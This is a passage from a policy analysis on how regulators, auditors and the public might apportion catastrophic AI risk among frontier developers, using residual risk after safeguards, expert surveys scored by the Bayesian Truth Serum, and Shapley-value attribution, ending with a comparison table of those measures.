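Mandatory reporting helps if the definition of a reportable incident is wide enough. The *FRONTIER Act*'s July version counts any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its parameters as a critical safety incident, whereas California requires that someone die or suffer injury. A regulator applying the wider definition would have a much longer list of incidents. To compare companies, it would still have to know how well each one monitors its models. It could learn this by, for example, having auditors stage the same incidents at every company.

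### Risk left after safeguards

Most people who ask for a risk share probably want to know how much danger remains after a developer's precautions. A simple version multiplies the danger a model would pose without safeguards, $h$, by the fraction that the safeguards fail to prevent:

$$r = h \times (1 - e)$$

Here $e$ is the effectiveness of the safeguards. Suppose A's model would have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and A's safeguards remove 90% of that risk, leaving 0.4%. B's model would have a 1% chance without safeguards, and B's weaker safeguards remove half of it, leaving 0.5%. B then has 56% of their combined remaining risk. But if A's safeguards remove only 80%, A has 0.8% left, and its share rises from 44% to 62%. A's safeguards would sound good at either level, but the difference doubles A's remaining risk and gives A the larger share.

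Nobody can measure $h$ or $e$ this precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices, especially because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. Publishing it would help with tracing, but a test can show only how often a safeguard stopped the attacks that testers thought to try.

Trout would get around the lack of measurements by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. His method is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards people for honest answers even when nobody can check the answers:

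1. Each expert estimates how likely a given disaster is, and also predicts how the other experts will answer.
2. The organisers compare the actual answers with the predictions.
3. Experts earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If the group expects 20% of experts to choose "above 1%" and 35% do, that answer earns a reward.

People who sincerely hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than others do. Each expert therefore expects the honest answer to be the one most likely to be more common than the group predicts, provided they believe that a large enough majority of the others will be honest too.

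A developer has a reason to understate the danger, since its fee depends on the result. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards for honesty, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine collusion heavily. The method lets developers reveal what their secrets imply about risk without revealing the secrets.

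It is less clear that the method would work for individual developers. The people who know most about a model's hidden faults work for the company that made it, so ignoring their answers discards the most useful private information. Trout's sample question is also about an AI trained with a given amount of compute, so it would produce the same estimate for careful and careless developers who use that amount. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

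Catastrophe bond prices could in theory also combine private information, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that the bonds' complexity and investors' lack of information will limit this in practice. Surveys and bond prices only combine what people already believe, so they can't supply evidence that none of those people has.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would make secrecy less attractive by shifting the burden of proof to developers. It borrows from the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each company that contributed is liable for its share unless it demonstrates otherwise. An estimator could apply the same idea to safeguards by counting only the protection a developer can prove. If A claims that its safeguards prevent 90% of the danger but can prove only 50%, it would count as having 2% left. Its share against B would then be 80%, which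 gives A a strong reason to disclose its tests. However, no test can currently prove either figure, so an honest company may be unable to prove its case however much it publishes.

Assessors may find it easier to judge whether safeguards are adequate. The July bill would license outside organisations to decide whether the largest developers take enough precautions for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Their verdict might help a regulator, but two developers could both pass with very different amounts of risk remaining.

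### Contribution by the Shapley value

Simple measures also ignore the ways in which developers make each other more dangerous, for example by racing. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, takes this into account. It imagines every possible group of developers, works out how much a given developer adds to the danger of each group it could join, and averages the results. For a set $N$ of $n$ developers, developer $i$'s contribution is

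$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the probability of catastrophe if only the developers in group $S$ exist, and $|S|$ is the number of developers in it. The fraction gives the same weight to every order in which developers could enter the industry.

In an invented case with two developers, the probability of catastrophe is 2% with A alone, 1% with B alone, and 5% with both, because competition makes each less careful. A adds 2 percentage points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, when the probability rises from 1% to 5%, for an average of 3. B adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 2. The two averages add up to the full 5 points, so A's share of the risk is 60% and B's is 40%.

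Lawyers and economists have developed this approach for other kinds of harm. *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages* (Napel and Welter, 2017) applies it to an EU rule that requires members of a price-fixing cartel to share compensation according to their "relative responsibility". In one example, a customer bought only from the first of three firms. Simple rules based on sales, revenue or profits would assign the third firm between 22% and 47% of the damages. But the third firm's participation affected this customer's price less than the other two firms' participation did, because those two were closer competitors.

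Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that a weighted version of the Shapley value corresponds to how American tort law divides damages, first by causation and then by responsibility. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. It relies on a proof that only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions: the members' shares add up to the group's blame, members who contribute equally receive equal blame, and a member's blame never falls when their contributions increase.

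The Shapley value also assigns a share of the risk to a developer who argues that somebody else would have done the same. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5% whether A acts alone, B acts alone or both act. Removing either one from the pair changes nothing, so each could claim to have contributed nothing. The Shapley value gives each 2.5 percentage points. Ferey and Dehez apply it in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* to cases in which more wrongdoers acted than were needed to cause the harm.

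The probabilities are hard to estimate, and the shares depend on them. If A alone could have anywhere from a 1% to a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other two figures stay the same, A's share ranges from 50% to 80%. An estimator needs a probability for each possible group of developers, which means 31 probabilities for five developers and 1,023 for ten. Only their relative sizes matter, because overestimating every probability by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged. But people disagree about the relative sizes too, especially about how much of the danger comes from competition.

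Full disclosure would not supply these probabilities. Even if A published its compute, its internal models and every incident, it still wouldn't know how quickly or carefully it would have worked if B had never existed. Only one of the groups exists, and nobody knows the chance of catastrophe even for that one. Cartel damages are easier to work out because economists can observe real prices and use models of competition to estimate what a smaller cartel would have charged.

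Napel and Welter suggest an approximation for cases with little data. It starts from an equal split, then corrects for whether the damage tends to be greater with a particular firm than without it. For AI developers, the corrections would be guesses. Secrecy has no consistent effect on the result, but it gives companies room to dispute it. Developer A gains if outsiders believe that it would be harmless alone and that developer B made it hurry, so A has a reason to hide signs that its models were already dangerous, and B has a reason to publicise them.

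### Which observers can use which measure

The table assumes the laws as of December 2026 and an auditor who works with one developer. A measure is "usable" if the observer could calculate it well enough to compare developers, even if it leaves out some of the risk.

| Measure | Public | Regulator | Auditor with access by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | Usable as a range: fair estimates exist for five American developers | Usable once every developer has given its total, which no law yet requires; officials could check it against invoices | Usable as a range: exact for one company, outside estimates for the rest |
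| Compute in final training runs | Unusable: estimates for closed models can be wrong by a factor of ten | Usable as a range: EU documentation allows a 30% error and may not cover models that stay in-house | Unusable: rivals' runs remain unknown |
| Lead in capability | Usable as a range: large gaps are reliable, but hidden leads can reverse small ones | Usable as a range: reports cover models on their way to market better than internal ones | Usable as a range: the hidden lead is known for only one company |
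| Reach of deployment | Usable as a range: some companies publish revenue, but accounting differs | Usable if officials require one definition of revenue; internal models still count as zero | Usable as a range: exact for one company, published figures for the rest |
| AI-run research | Unusable: only Anthropic has published detailed figures | Unusable: summaries contain no common measurement | Unusable: no comparable figures from rivals |
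| Count of incidents | Unusable: the count rewards poor monitoring and silence | Usable as a range if the legal definition is wide and officials can test how well companies detect incidents | Unusable: shows one company's log but not its rivals' |
| Risk left after safeguards | Unusable: safeguards and test results are mostly secret | Unusable: reports describe precautions but can't establish a probability | Unusable: tests can find weaknesses but can't measure the remaining risk |
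| Shapley value | Unusable: it needs probabilities for groups of developers that have never existed | Unusable: no power to demand documents can produce those probabilities | Unusable: the developer doesn't know them either |
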